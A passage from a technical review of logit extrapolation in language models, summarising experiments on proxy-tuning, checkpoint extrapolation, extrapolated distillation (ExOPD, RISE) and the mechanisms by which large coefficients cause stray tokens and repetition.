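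The single-network experiments fit the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues trained the added layer of Llama 3.1 8B at three KL strengths and obtained Arena-Hard scores of 10.5 at β = 0.1, 25.4 at 0.01 and 23.2 at 0.001, the last with a lower learning rate. The model trained at 0.1 was thus badly over-regularised. Weakening the penalty from 0.01 to 0.001 did not improve the score, but decoding at λ = 2 from a layer trained at β = 0.005 reached 34.3.

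### Scores that fall as win rates rise

On Qwen2.5 7B, extrapolating with the added layer improved first answers but worsened follow-up answers. As λ increased from 1 to 2, the first-turn MT-Bench score rose from 8.21 to 8.51, while the second-turn score fell from 6.70 to 5.58. The reference model scored 7.01 on the second turn, so the decline began with preference training. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations.

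They tested this explanation by giving the reference model another pass through multi-turn demonstrations before the preference training, which led to a second-turn score of 7.06 at λ = 2. They could also change λ between turns without retraining. A λ of 2 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second gave a second-turn score of 7.71, higher than the reference model's own. The fully tuned Qwen2.5 7B did not have this problem, and its second-turn score rose from 7.80 to 8.28 when λ went from 1 to 2. The loss therefore seems to come from how the added layer learned its task, and a larger λ made it worse.

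Mathematics shows a more general cost:

| Added-layer model | Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 57.01 | 60.05 | 60.65 | 57.92 | 54.74 |
| | TruthfulQA | 54.29 | 54.83 | 56.90 | 59.98 | 61.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 82.22 | 77.75 | 72.71 | 68.99 | 65.50 |
| | TruthfulQA | 56.37 | 57.26 | 58.44 | 59.59 | 61.05 |

For Qwen2.5 7B, preference training lowered the GSM8K score by 9.5 points, and extrapolating to λ = 2 lowered it by another 7.2. TruthfulQA scores rose steadily for both models. In three of the four rows, a λ above 1 continued the trend that training had started, whether good or bad. The exception was Llama's mathematics score, which training raised by 3.6 points but which was lower at λ = 2 than before training. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, moved by about a point or less between λ = 1 and λ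 = 2.

A small experiment with reinforcement learning gave no support for raising λ above 1. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 32 mathematics problems and tested it on the same 32. It solved 12 at λ = 0, 17 at λ = 0.5, 15 at λ = 1 and 13 at λ = 1.5. Because the test was so small and included no new problems, these differences are weak evidence of how the model would do on other problems.

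Extrapolation can also help in the opposite direction, away from the change that training made. In the follow-up, Zhu and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and trained an added layer on short solutions. Setting λ = 0 gives the original model's long reasoning, and λ = 1 gives the tuned model's short style. Values above 1 made solutions shorter and less accurate. Negative values made them longer and raised accuracy over the original model by nearly 4% on average on two sets of AIME competition problems and MATH-500. A negative λ is the same calculation as a coefficient above 1 with the roles of the two models reversed. At λ = −0.5, for example, the decoder multiplies the original model's logits by 1.5 and subtracts half the tuned model's.

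### Truthfulness and informativeness in proxy-tuning

A model can raise its TruthfulQA score while becoming less informative, because declining to answer avoids false statements. In their 2024 proxy-tuning experiments, Liu and colleagues steered a larger Llama 2 base model with the 7-billion-parameter chat and base pair, and varied λ from 0.2 to 2. They recorded the percentage of responses that were truthful separately from the percentage that were informative.

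Truthfulness kept rising up to λ = 2, but informativeness peaked at λ = 0.4, well below the ordinary setting of 1, and then fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that a little instruction tuning helps the model address the question, while too much makes it more likely to decline to answer. No single λ was best on both measures. A service that must avoid false claims might accept the less informative answers at λ = 2, while one that needs informative answers might prefer a value below 1.

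### Transfer results that are not evidence for extrapolation

The main proxy-tuning results all use the ordinary setting, λ = 1. At this setting, 92.3% of the steered 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's TruthfulQA responses were truthful, compared with 85.8% for the official chat model of the same size. Slightly fewer were informative (92.8% compared with 93.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that steering at decoding time may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages.

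The same setting helped with narrower skills. Using a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics as the small tuned model raised the 70-billion-parameter base model's score on the grade-school problems from 9.6% to 53.9%, while the small model alone scored 40.6%. The results on code were weaker. A small Python model raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 62.0% to 70.7% on one programming benchmark, but the small model alone scored 68.9%. On a second benchmark, the small model alone did better than the combination.

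*Logit Grafting* reports similar transfers for newer models. On mathematics benchmarks, a log-ratio from a 1.5-billion-parameter pair recovered 84–92% of the accuracy gap between a 7-billion-parameter base model and its fully post-trained version. A log-ratio from a Qwen pair of the same size raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K by 15%, after conversion between the two vocabularies. On most evaluations of alignment and truthfulness, the 7-billion-parameter base model combined with the log-ratio beat the small pair's post-trained model.

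Zhang (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to guide Qwen2.5-32B, which is 21 times its size. Average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks rose by a relative 24.5%, and by 29.1% in a variant that used DPO. These headline figures, like those for *Logit Grafting*, do not measure the effect of raising the coefficient from 1 to a higher value.

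### Extrapolating from an earlier checkpoint

A model trained briefly on scarce data might stop before it has learned enough. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied extrapolation in this setting in *EpiCoDe*. They fine-tuned four chat models on Chinese legal questions, grade-school mathematics and logical reasoning. The reference was the model after one pass through the data, and the tuned model was the same model after two. This is task-specific training, not preference alignment, but both models in the log-ratio come from a single run, and the scores are accuracies that need no judge.

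They chose λ from values between 1.1 and 2 (0.1 to 1 in the paper's notation), using separate development questions. The decoder considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the most likely token's probability under the tuned model. They repeated every experiment ten times with different random seeds. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the tuned model, in percentage points.

| Model | Law | Mathematics | Logic | Runs that improved, out of 30 |
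|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-7B-Chat | +0.51 | −0.41 | +1.24 | 20 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.88 | −0.26 | +0.74 | 20 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | +0.88 | +1.50 | +0.76 | 25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +1.25 | +4.68 | +3.17 | 30 |

The Llama model, which had seen the least Chinese text, gained the most. This fits the idea that extrapolation helps a model with more left to learn from its training data. On legal questions, the gains were concentrated in the third of the test set where the tuned model wrote its longest answers, at 1.39 to 2.03 points, compared with −0.18 to 0.48 points in the third with the shortest answers.

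Before decoding, the full EpiCoDe method also extrapolates the network's weights, moving them slightly further in the direction they changed between the two checkpoints. It then decodes with the log-ratio between this new model and the ordinary tuned one. The combination improved accuracy in 117 of 120 runs, compared with 95 for decoding with the two checkpoints and 102 for changing the weights alone. In a sweep on the logic task, the best λ for the decoding step was 1.2 for the two 7-billion-parameter models, 1.4 for the smallest model and 1.8 for Llama. At λ = 2, every model except Llama scored lower than at λ = 1.

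Tao and colleagues explain the benefit as a cancellation of errors. They treat each model's logits as the logits of an ideal model plus an error. Extrapolation then gives

combined error = λ × tuned error − (λ − 1) × reference error

If the reference model makes the same mistakes as the tuned model, but k times as large, the combined error is 1 − (λ − 1)(k − 1) times the tuned model's error. With λ = 1.5 and k = 1.2, it is 10% smaller than the tuned model's. If the two models' errors are independent, they do not reliably cancel, and the typical size of the combined error is √(λ² + (λ − 1)²k²) times that of the tuned model's. With the same values of λ and k, it is about 62% larger.

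On this account, the reference should be weaker than the tuned model but similar to it. Tao and colleagues tested this by keeping the weight-extrapolated model on the tuned side and changing the reference. The ordinary tuned model, the most similar to the extrapolated one, worked best. Using the original chat model from before fine-tuning often brought accuracy below that of ordinary fine-tuning, especially in mathematics. A smaller model was riskier still. With a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the reference for the 7-billion-parameter one, average accuracy in mathematics fell 7.73 points below the ordinary tuned model's, and in two runs it dropped from about 57% to about 16%.

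## Training a model toward the extrapolated distribution

Decoding at a λ above 1 requires running both the reference and tuned models every time the system generates text. A developer can avoid this by training a third model, the student, to give each token the probability that the extrapolated mixture would give it. Training still uses both models, but afterwards the student runs alone and takes the same compute as one ordinary model.

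The usual method is on-policy distillation. The student writes responses, a target distribution scores each token, and each update moves the student's probabilities towards the target. This may be more stable than decoding from the mixture directly. When a decoder draws a stray token from the mixture, both models must continue from text that neither was likely to write, and their log-ratio may be unreliable there. A student starts as a working model and changes a little with each update, so it learns on text it can produce. The developer can also stop early and test the result before release. But the target is still the mixture, so a student that matched it perfectly would have all its faults.

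### The ExOPD objective

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, call their version of this method ExOPD. The tuned model is the teacher, and the student maximises the average, over its own responses, of

λ × log [ teacher(y | x) / reference(y | x) ] − KL(student ‖ reference)

This is the standard alignment objective with the log-ratio as the reward and a KL strength of 1/λ. Its exact solution is therefore the extrapolated distribution for whole responses. At λ = 1 the reference cancels, which leaves ordinary distillation from the teacher. For any other value, the objective equals the average of

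(λ − 1) × log [ teacher(y | x) / reference(y | x) ] − KL(student ‖ teacher)

Above 1, the student therefore stays near the teacher but gets a bonus for whatever the teacher's own training favoured.

In practice, each token that the student samples gets a score:

log teacher − log student + (λ − 1) × (log teacher − log reference)

In the earlier example of a dangerous request, training made "I" a more likely opening and "Sure" a less likely one. Once the student matches the teacher, every score at λ = 1 is zero and learning stops. At λ = 1.25, "I" still scores about 0.27 and "Sure" about −0.35, so the student keeps making "I" more likely and "Sure" less likely.

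The exact gradient would also credit each token with the scores of all the tokens after it. Yang and colleagues leave out these later scores, as is common in distillation, and consider only the next token. Their student therefore fits each position separately and can at best match the token-by-token mixture. This shortcut omits the same factors as the decoding rule, though training could in principle have restored them.

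### Results on mathematics and code

The main experiment starts from Qwen3-4B in a mode that skips long reasoning before an answer. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make two teachers from it, one with 500 steps on 57,000 difficult mathematics problems and the other with 300 steps on 25,000 programming problems. They then trained the original model, which also served as the reference, towards each teacher for 50 steps. They tried λ values from 0 to 1.5 in increments of 0.25.

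A program checked the final answers in mathematics and ran unit tests on the code, so the gains do not depend on a judge's preferences. The table shows average accuracy in percent on four sets of competition problems and three programming benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B (λ = 0) | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Teacher after 100 more steps of reinforcement learning | 46.9 | not given |
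| Ordinary distillation (λ = 1) | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| ExOPD, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

A λ of 1.25 improved all seven benchmark scores by 0.8 to 2.0 points over ordinary distillation. The lead over the teacher was less even, at 4.7 points on the 2024 AIME competition but only 0.4 on the November 2025 HMMT, another mathematics contest. Sampling each mathematics problem 32 times reduces the noise in these scores, but it does not show how much they would vary between training runs.

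The gain cannot come from loosening a KL penalty, because the reinforcement learning that produced the teachers had none. Unfinished training is a more plausible explanation. When Yang and colleagues trained the teachers for 1,200 steps, the mathematics teacher scored 51.9, well above any score they had reached by extrapolating from the 500-step version. Extrapolating from these stronger teachers added 0.3 points in mathematics and 1.2 in code, so longer training removed most of the benefit in mathematics but not in code.

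At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and scores fell. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the student learning to exploit tokens whose log-ratios are too large because of some bias in the models. Token D in the four-token example may be one of these. Sampling delays the problem because a very rare token gets a score only when the student produces it, but each time the token is rewarded, the student becomes more likely to produce it again.

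Responses kept getting longer as λ rose past 1, on both mathematics and code. Yang and colleagues suspect that the implicit reward favors longer responses. The answer checker gives no credit for length itself, though longer working may help a model reach the right answer. Longer responses also take more compute to generate.

The students trained at λ = 1.25 beat their teachers even when the evaluation sampled from the full vocabulary at temperature 1, so they did not need a truncation rule at decoding time. The paper does not compare them with direct decoding from the same mixture, so we cannot tell whether training made the text more stable or whether 1.25 was mild enough to be safe with either method.

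The method also merged the two specialists into one student. At λ = 1.25, this student averaged 47.7 in mathematics and 62.0 on code, above each teacher in its own field. Ordinary distillation scored 60.6 on code, below the code teacher. Yang and colleagues also tried averaging the two teachers' weights and extrapolating from the original model's weights. The resulting model scored higher on code (62.6) but lower in mathematics (45.0).

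When the teacher is larger than the student, the choice of reference matters more. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher and the untrained student as the reference, a λ of 1.25 raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's mathematics average from 23.1 to 25.4 and a 4-billion-parameter student's from 42.6 to 45.3. The log-ratio in this set-up reflects both the teacher's training and the difference in size between the models. In a separate test with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, using the version of the teacher from before reinforcement learning as the reference improved the results further. Developers can do this only if they have that earlier version, and running it adds to the compute needed for training.

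### Training on existing solutions

In their 2025 work on flexible realignment, Zhu and colleagues also trained a student to match the mixture, but they used text from an existing dataset. Their method, training-time realignment, minimises the KL divergence between the student and the mixture at each token. The reference was a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The tuned model was DeepScaleR, which other developers had trained from the reference with about 3,800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues trained the reference model for 200 steps on batches of 16 solutions, each between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens long.

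| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.00 | 19.58 | 80.23 | – |
| Student, λ = 0.5 | 38.33 | 28.75 | 83.70 | 17.42% |
| DeepScaleR (tuned model) | 37.50 | 30.41 | 85.20 | 33.86% |
| Student, λ = 1.5 | 41.25 | 30.83 | 85.20 | 37.48% |
| Student, λ = 2 | 37.50 | 28.33 | 84.98 | 42.11% |
| Student, λ = 5 | 31.25 | 27.50 | 83.95 | 47.83% |
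| Student, λ = 10 | 29.58 | 25.00 | 81.58 | 50.83% |

DeepScaleR's training had shortened the model's solutions, and a larger λ shortened them further, the opposite of what happened with ExOPD. Raising λ to 2 reduced token use further with little loss of accuracy. The improvement at λ = 1.5 is less certain. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so with eight attempts at each, the lead of 3.75 points over DeepScaleR is nine correct answers out of 240. The comparison also lacks a student trained at λ = 1, which would show how much of the change comes from distillation.

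The student at λ = 10 still solved most of MATH-500, while ExOPD already had problems at 1.5, possibly because the student never got close to its target in 200 short steps. A second round of training supports this explanation. Zhu and colleagues took the student from λ = 2 as the new tuned model, kept the original reference and applied λ = 2 again. If each student had matched its target, the result would equal that of a single round at λ = 4. Instead, the second round cut tokens by 54.63%, more than the single round at λ = 10 did. A third round brought accuracy on AIME 2024 down to 14.58%. The evaluation also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which drops the least likely tokens, so some faults in the students' probabilities may not have shown up in the text.

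*AlignDistil* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an extrapolated target for alignment training and varies the amount of extrapolation from token to token. The student model can learn from its own responses or from existing ones.

### Extrapolation as a forecast of further training

If a model's log-probabilities changed at a constant rate during training, a coefficient above 1 would predict what a longer run would produce. For checkpoints at steps t₀ and t₁, the mixture would match the model at a later step t′ when

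λ = (t′ − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

With checkpoints at steps 0 and 600, for example, a λ of 1.5 would correspond to step 900.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards comes close to this. They took a fixed set of solutions written by the base model and tracked each token's log-probability during training. For each token they calculated R², the share of the variation in its log-probability that a straight line explains. The values clustered near 0.8 and were typically above 0.7 in all 13 set-ups, which covered three training algorithms and models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while "alternatively" became less likely. The tokens that changed most also tended to follow a straight line most closely.

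The network's weights showed the same pattern, but supervised fine-tuning of the same base model gave R² values of only about 0.4. Wang and colleagues trace the difference to noise in the reward. A correct step gets negative credit if the solution later goes wrong, and a mistake gets positive credit if the model recovers. Over many updates these errors largely cancel, leaving a steady drift towards the most common successful patterns. Adding token-level noise to supervised fine-tuning raised the median R² of the weights from 0.426 to 0.582, though still more noise lowered it. Since ordinary fine-tuning gave a less linear result, the gap between a chat model and its base may not be equally linear.

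Wang and colleagues then decoded from extrapolated logits without further training. Average accuracy across three mathematics benchmarks and one code benchmark was 46.7%, up from 44.8% for the trained model. The largest relative gain was on code, but the baseline there was 17.9%, well below the 27–29% that models trained with standard reinforcement learning scored in another of their experiments.

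Extrapolating the weights also helped up to a point. From checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at a predicted step of about 900, or λ = 3, and then declined. Small errors in the estimated direction grow with λ, so Wang and colleagues tried alternating between real training and extrapolation. When they alternated 20 real steps with 100 extrapolated ones, the model needed 180 real steps in total to match the accuracy that ordinary training reached after 1,100. To reach a higher accuracy of 40%, they had to alternate 100 real steps with 100 extrapolated ones, which took 900 real steps in total and was only 1.6 times as fast as ordinary training.

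The forecast does not fully explain the ExOPD result. Under linear extrapolation, applying a λ of 1.25 to a 500-step run corresponds to 125 further steps. Yang and colleagues' teacher gained 0.9 points from 100 real steps, but their extrapolated student scored 2.0 points above the teacher. The difference may come from distillation, which gives feedback on every token, or from variation between runs.

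### Extrapolating during reinforcement learning

ExOPD keeps the same teacher throughout distillation, whereas *RISE*, from Li and colleagues, builds a new one after every reinforcement-learning update. It does this by extrapolating from an earlier version of the model, the anchor, through the updated one. It then distils this teacher into the student on the same batch of responses as the update. By default, λ starts at 1.2 and falls linearly to 1 by the end of training.

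Li and colleagues tested two ways to build the teacher. The logit-space version uses the same mixture as ExOPD. The weight-space version applies the same arithmetic to the network's parameters:

teacher weights = anchor weights + λ × (updated weights − anchor weights)

The two versions would be identical if a network's logits were a linear function of its weights. Otherwise, the logit-space teacher is a first-order approximation of the weight-space one. Extrapolating the weights produces a complete model, so a single network makes the predictions at every position, but that model has to process the text at every distillation step. The logit-space version needs only two passes over the batch, after which the program can store the teacher's probabilities.

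Storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position would take too much memory, so the logit-space version keeps only the 100 most likely tokens under the updated model (20 for code) and combines the rest into one "tail bucket". It then extrapolates the probabilities of these tokens and the bucket. Li and colleagues consider the error negligible at their values of λ, since the 100 tokens usually hold more than 99% of the probability. They acknowledge that a token outside the list could have a large log-ratio, in which case full extrapolation would promote it.

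The bucket also protects against that kind of token. In the four-token example, suppose C and D share a bucket. The bucket's probability falls from 0.10 under the reference model to 0.05 under the tuned one, so its ratio is 0.5 even though D's own probability rises tenfold. At λ = 5, token A then gets a probability of about 0.98, whereas the full rule gave it 0.21 and D 0.79. Li and colleagues limit the effect of extreme targets in another way, by replacing the KL divergence in training with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that cannot exceed log 2 at any position.

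The table compares average accuracy on mathematics with that of GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that *RISE* builds on.

| Starting model | GRPO alone | RISE, logit space | RISE, weight space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.4 | 50.2 | 49.2 |
| OLMo3-7B | 47.6 | 56.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 28.0 | 29.2 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on mathematics and science | 40.2 | 43.3 | 44.8 |

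Neither version was better on every task. The weight-space version did clearly better on two tasks that require a series of actions. It completed 84.4% of household tasks in the simulated environment ALFWorld, against 78.1% for the logit-space version and 75.0% for GRPO. In a simulated online shop, it succeeded 74.2% of the time, against 68.0% for the logit-space version and 63.3% for GRPO. On code, both versions learned faster than GRPO but finished at about the same accuracy.

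The gains in mathematics persisted across three runs. On Qwen3-8B, the weight-space version averaged 62.4 and GRPO 60.1, each with a spread of 0.2. Extra computation explains only part of the difference, because giving GRPO a second pass over each batch raised its scores to 60.5 on Qwen3-8B and 47.3 on Qwen3-1.7B. Li and colleagues sampled without truncation in these tests too. *RISE* also increased the share of AIME 2024 problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved at least once in 16 attempts, by 9.6 points in the logit-space version, so it did more than help the model solve already solvable problems more reliably.

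Much of the gain depends on the choice of anchor. With the previous checkpoint as the anchor, the logit-space version scored 46.2 on Qwen3-1.7B, less than a point above GRPO. A slowly updated average of past checkpoints raised this to 50.2. On OLMo3-7B the previous checkpoint did better, scoring 56.4 against 50.1 for the average. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen's individual updates are noisier and benefit from averaging. They used these results to choose a different anchor for each model family, so a developer working with a new model would probably see a smaller gain before tuning the anchor.

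The loop needed both the outcome reward and distillation. Without the outcome reward, each extrapolation amplified the change from the previous distillation, and training collapsed within 60 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 2.4%, and responses grew from about 2,000 tokens to the 8,000-token limit. Without distillation, when the extrapolated weights were used directly as the next model, training remained stable, but the averages were only 60.3 on Qwen3-8B and 45.6 on Qwen3-1.7B, almost the same as GRPO's. This result is less favourable to weight extrapolation than the speed-ups Wang and colleagues report, though they measured how soon a model reached a given accuracy, not its accuracy at the end of a full run.

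The starting value of λ mattered little between 1.2 and 1.5. On Qwen3-8B, the logit-space version averaged 62.5 when λ started at 1.2, 62.3 at 1.3 and 61.9 at 1.5, but preliminary runs at 2.0 diverged. Keeping λ at 1.2 throughout gave 61.8, slightly below every schedule that reduced λ, the best of which reached 63.0.

Li and colleagues explain the need to reduce λ with a model of training as a straight path to an optimum. If the current model has covered a fraction p of the distance, extrapolating from the start of the path brings it closer to the optimum only when

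1 < λ < 2/p − 1

Halfway along the path, any λ up to 3 helps, but at 90% of the distance the limit is about 1.22. The real path is not quite straight. In the reported runs, a single direction accounted for 68% of the variation in the weights, and three directions accounted for about 87%.

They tested the prediction on Qwen3-1.7B by taking saved GRPO checkpoints and extrapolating their weights further from the starting model. With the checkpoint from 50 training steps, a λ of 2 raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 7.3 points. With the 100-step checkpoint, the same λ lowered accuracy by 15 points, and with the 200-step checkpoint, even a λ of 1.5 lowered it by 7.7 points.

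## How large coefficients produce stray tokens, repetition and incoherence

A large λ promotes stray tokens, which have high log-ratios by accident but don't fit the context. It can also concentrate the remaining probability on fewer sensible tokens, which makes the text more repetitive. The chance of a stray token at any one position may be small, but a response has hundreds of positions, and each stray token changes the context for everything after it.

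### Why log-ratios are unreliable for rare tokens

In any context, a language model gives almost no probability to most of its vocabulary. Alignment training rarely acts directly on these tail tokens. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the tokens that the model samples, so a token with a probability of one in a billion gets feedback about once in a billion positions. DPO trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. The logits of tail tokens still change because the network computes all logits from the same weights, so their log-ratios are mostly a side effect of updates meant for other tokens.

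The KL penalty does little to limit these side effects, because it weights each log-ratio by the token's probability under the tuned model. If tuning raises a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.7, that token adds about 0.24 to the KL divergence. A tenfold rise from one in a billion to one in a hundred million adds only about 0.00000002. Training therefore does little to keep the second log-ratio accurate, but extrapolation multiplies both by the same λ.

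*Contrastive Decoding* reports a case in which a tail token had the highest log-ratio of any token. The correct next token was the year "1961", to which the large expert model gave a probability of 0.1. The token "NetMessage" made no sense there, and its probability was about 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small amateur model. The expert's probability was roughly 37,500 times the amateur's, which gave "NetMessage" a log-ratio of 10.6, well above that of "1961".

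This method scores tokens by the log-ratio alone, but a moderate λ could also produce stray tokens. If both models gave a sensible token a probability of 10%, its log-ratio would be zero, and "NetMessage" would overtake it at a λ of about 2.6. If both gave it 99%, "NetMessage" would overtake it at about 2.9. The two models here differ in size and were trained separately. A tuned model starts as a copy of its reference, so the two probably disagree less about such tokens, which would raise these thresholds.

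The same paper has an example of the opposite error, in which a correct token can be passed over because its log-ratio is too low. Both models gave a probability of nearly 0.99 to the fragment that completes "unicorn", so its log-ratio was only 0.0006.

Sanchez and colleagues show the same thing in a generated story about a dragon over Paris. At each step they ranked the vocabulary by the log-ratio between a model with the prompt and the same model without it. Many of the top tokens fitted the theme, such as "swoop" and "Cathedral". But when only the fragment "el" was needed to complete "Eiffel", the top tokens included "Armory", "Library" and "restrooms". Elsewhere they included the fragments "ukong" and "skelet", and variants such as "dragon", "dragons" and "DRAGON". This is one example, chosen to illustrate how guidance works, so we can't tell from it how often such tokens reach the top.

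Some broader evidence also suggests that implicit rewards are less reliable on unfamiliar text. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with separately trained reward models. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but on five datasets that differed from it, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. These losses are modest, but they are for predicting human preferences between responses. A response's log-ratio is a sum over many tokens, most of them ordinary, so individual errors can partly cancel, whereas the error on a single tail token could be much larger.

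### How the error grows with λ

A simple illustration shows how quickly these errors can matter. Suppose that training had no real effect on the tail, and that each tail token's log-ratio is random noise from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. Extrapolation multiplies a token's weight by the exponential of λ times its noise. The average of this factor is

exp( λ² × σ² / 2 )

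The average exceeds 1 even though the noise is as often negative as positive, because the exponential increases the weight of tokens with positive noise by more than it reduces the weight of tokens with negative noise. The table assumes that σ is 1, that the tail has 0.1% of the probability under the reference model, and that the total weight of the other tokens stays the same.

| λ | Average growth in tail weight | Tail's share of the probability | Chance of at least one tail token in 100 |
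|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times | 0.16% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 3.1 times | 0.31% | 26% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.73% | 52% |
| 3 | 90 times | 8.3% | over 99.9% |

Because λ is squared in the exponent, going from 2 to 3 does far more damage than going from 1 to 2. Most of the added weight also goes to a few tokens. If all tail tokens start out equally likely, half of the tail's expected weight comes from the 2.3% of tokens boosted most at λ = 2, and from about one token in 740 at λ = 3.

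The results depend heavily on the tail noise σ, which is assumed to be 1 rather than measured. Only the product of λ and σ matters, so doubling σ has the same effect as doubling λ. At λ = 2, a σ of 0.5 would leave the tail with 0.16% of the probability, while a σ of 2 would give it about three quarters. A model with less tail noise could therefore tolerate a much higher λ.

The table also assumes that training made the tail slightly heavier, since its share is already 0.16% at λ = 1. If training left the tuned model's tail at 0.1%, the growth factors would be 2.7 at λ = 2 and 20 at λ = 3, and the chances of at least one tail token in 100 tokens would be 24% and 86%. In a real model, the total weight of the common tokens usually grows with λ too, which reduces the tail's share. Noise with more extreme values than a normal distribution would increase that share.

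### When a larger coefficient stops helping

Whether a larger λ improves the text depends on how log-ratios relate to the quality of what follows. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, derive this relationship for masked diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. They use classifier-free guidance, and for λ slightly above 1 they show that

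change in the chance of success ≈ (λ − 1) × covariance( log-ratio, later success )

A finished text succeeds if it meets a stated requirement, such as including certain words. Later success is the probability that the text will succeed if the model completes it without further guidance. A small increase in λ helps only when the covariance is positive, which means that options with higher log-ratios tend to lead to better continuations.

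The same reasoning applies to choosing a single token at any λ, if the covariance is computed with the token probabilities at that λ. At a moderate λ, almost all the probability is on sensible tokens, and the ones that training favoured may well lead to better text. At a high λ, much of the probability is on stray tokens that have very high log-ratios but poor continuations. The covariance can then become negative, in which case raising λ further makes the text worse. This would explain why so many quality scores rise with λ at first and then fall.

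Zhou and colleagues found that guidance raised the chance of success at relatively few steps, mostly early in generation. They tested LLaDA-Instruct, a masked diffusion model, on 13 kinds of task with 200 prompts each, usually at λ = 3. In every task, guidance helped on some prompts and did harm on others. Amplifying the log-ratio still amplifies its errors at steps where guidance brings no gain.

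### How stray tokens add up over a response

If the tail's share of the probability is s at every position, the chance of at least one tail token in n positions is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

The last column of the table shows the resulting probability that a 1,000-token response would contain at least one tail token, which is 81% at λ = 1, 95% at λ = 1.5 and 99.9% at λ = 2. Long reasoning adds more tokens and so more chances for a tail token to appear. In Zhang's experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote about 6,070 tokens per answer when a small reasoning model guided it, up from about 1,170 without guidance. At the shares in the table, an answer of this length would contain about 10 tail tokens at λ = 1 and 45 at λ = 2.

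Not every tail token ruins a response. Some are just odd word choices or different spellings. Ordinary sampling also produces unusual words, and a model can often continue sensibly after one. The calculation assumes that the decoder samples from the whole vocabulary. With greedy decoding, a modest total probability spread over thousands of tail tokens would have no effect.

Worse, stray tokens can lead to more stray tokens. After a nonsensical token, both models are continuing text unlike anything in their training data, so their predictions and the log-ratio between them are less reliable. Suppose λ is 2 and a stray token raises σ from 1 to 1.5. The tail's share of the probability then rises from 0.73% to 8.3%, the same as at λ = 3 with σ = 1. The chance of another tail token within the next ten rises from 7% to 58%. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how a response could start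 well and then break down quickly.

*Contrastive Decoding* describes a milder form of this problem in ordinary sampling, where unlucky token choices compound over a long text and make it lose coherence or drift off topic. Extrapolation worsens the problem whenever it makes such choices more frequent. Such errors may also explain why ExOPD's training became unstable at λ = 1.5.

### How sharpening causes repetition

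Repetition can occur even without errors in the tail. Once a phrase is in the context, a language model may assign a high probability to repeating it. In an example from the same paper, a large model put much of its probability on "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which had already appeared, and greedy decoding produced a highly repetitive continuation. Extrapolation makes such loops harder to escape if the tuned model is more likely than the reference model to repeat itself.

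Suppose a ten-token sentence has just appeared, and at each position the model either keeps repeating it or writes something else. The reference model keeps repeating it with probability 0.80, and the tuned model with probability 0.95.

| λ | Chance of repeating the next token | Chance of repeating the whole sentence | Average number of further repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 11% | 0.1 |
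| 1 | 0.95 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 90% | 8.6 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 98% | 42 |

Raising the probability of continuing the loop from 0.95 to 0.989 cuts the chance of leaving it at each token by more than three quarters, from 0.05 to 0.011. The example leaves out the possibility that each repeat also makes the next one more likely.

Extrapolation can also break a loop. If the two models' probabilities were swapped, so that the reference repeated itself more than the tuned model, the chance of repeating the next token at λ = 2 would be only 0.46. Contrastive decoding relies on this effect, because small models are more prone to repetition than large ones. Raising λ would therefore make loops more likely if alignment training favoured stock phrases, and less likely if the training reduced repetition.

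*Contrastive Decoding* measured diversity by counting how many of the two-, three- and four-token sequences in a text were unique. On stories, its method scored 0.83 with a 1.5-billion-parameter expert, against 0.94 for sampling from the most probable tokens. With a 13-billion-parameter expert, the gap narrowed to 0.89 against 0.93. The method's text was still much more diverse than that of greedy decoding, and human raters found it more coherent than the sampled text. The method combines the limit of a very large λ with a plausibility constraint and a search for the highest-scoring text, so the loss of diversity is not due to λ alone.

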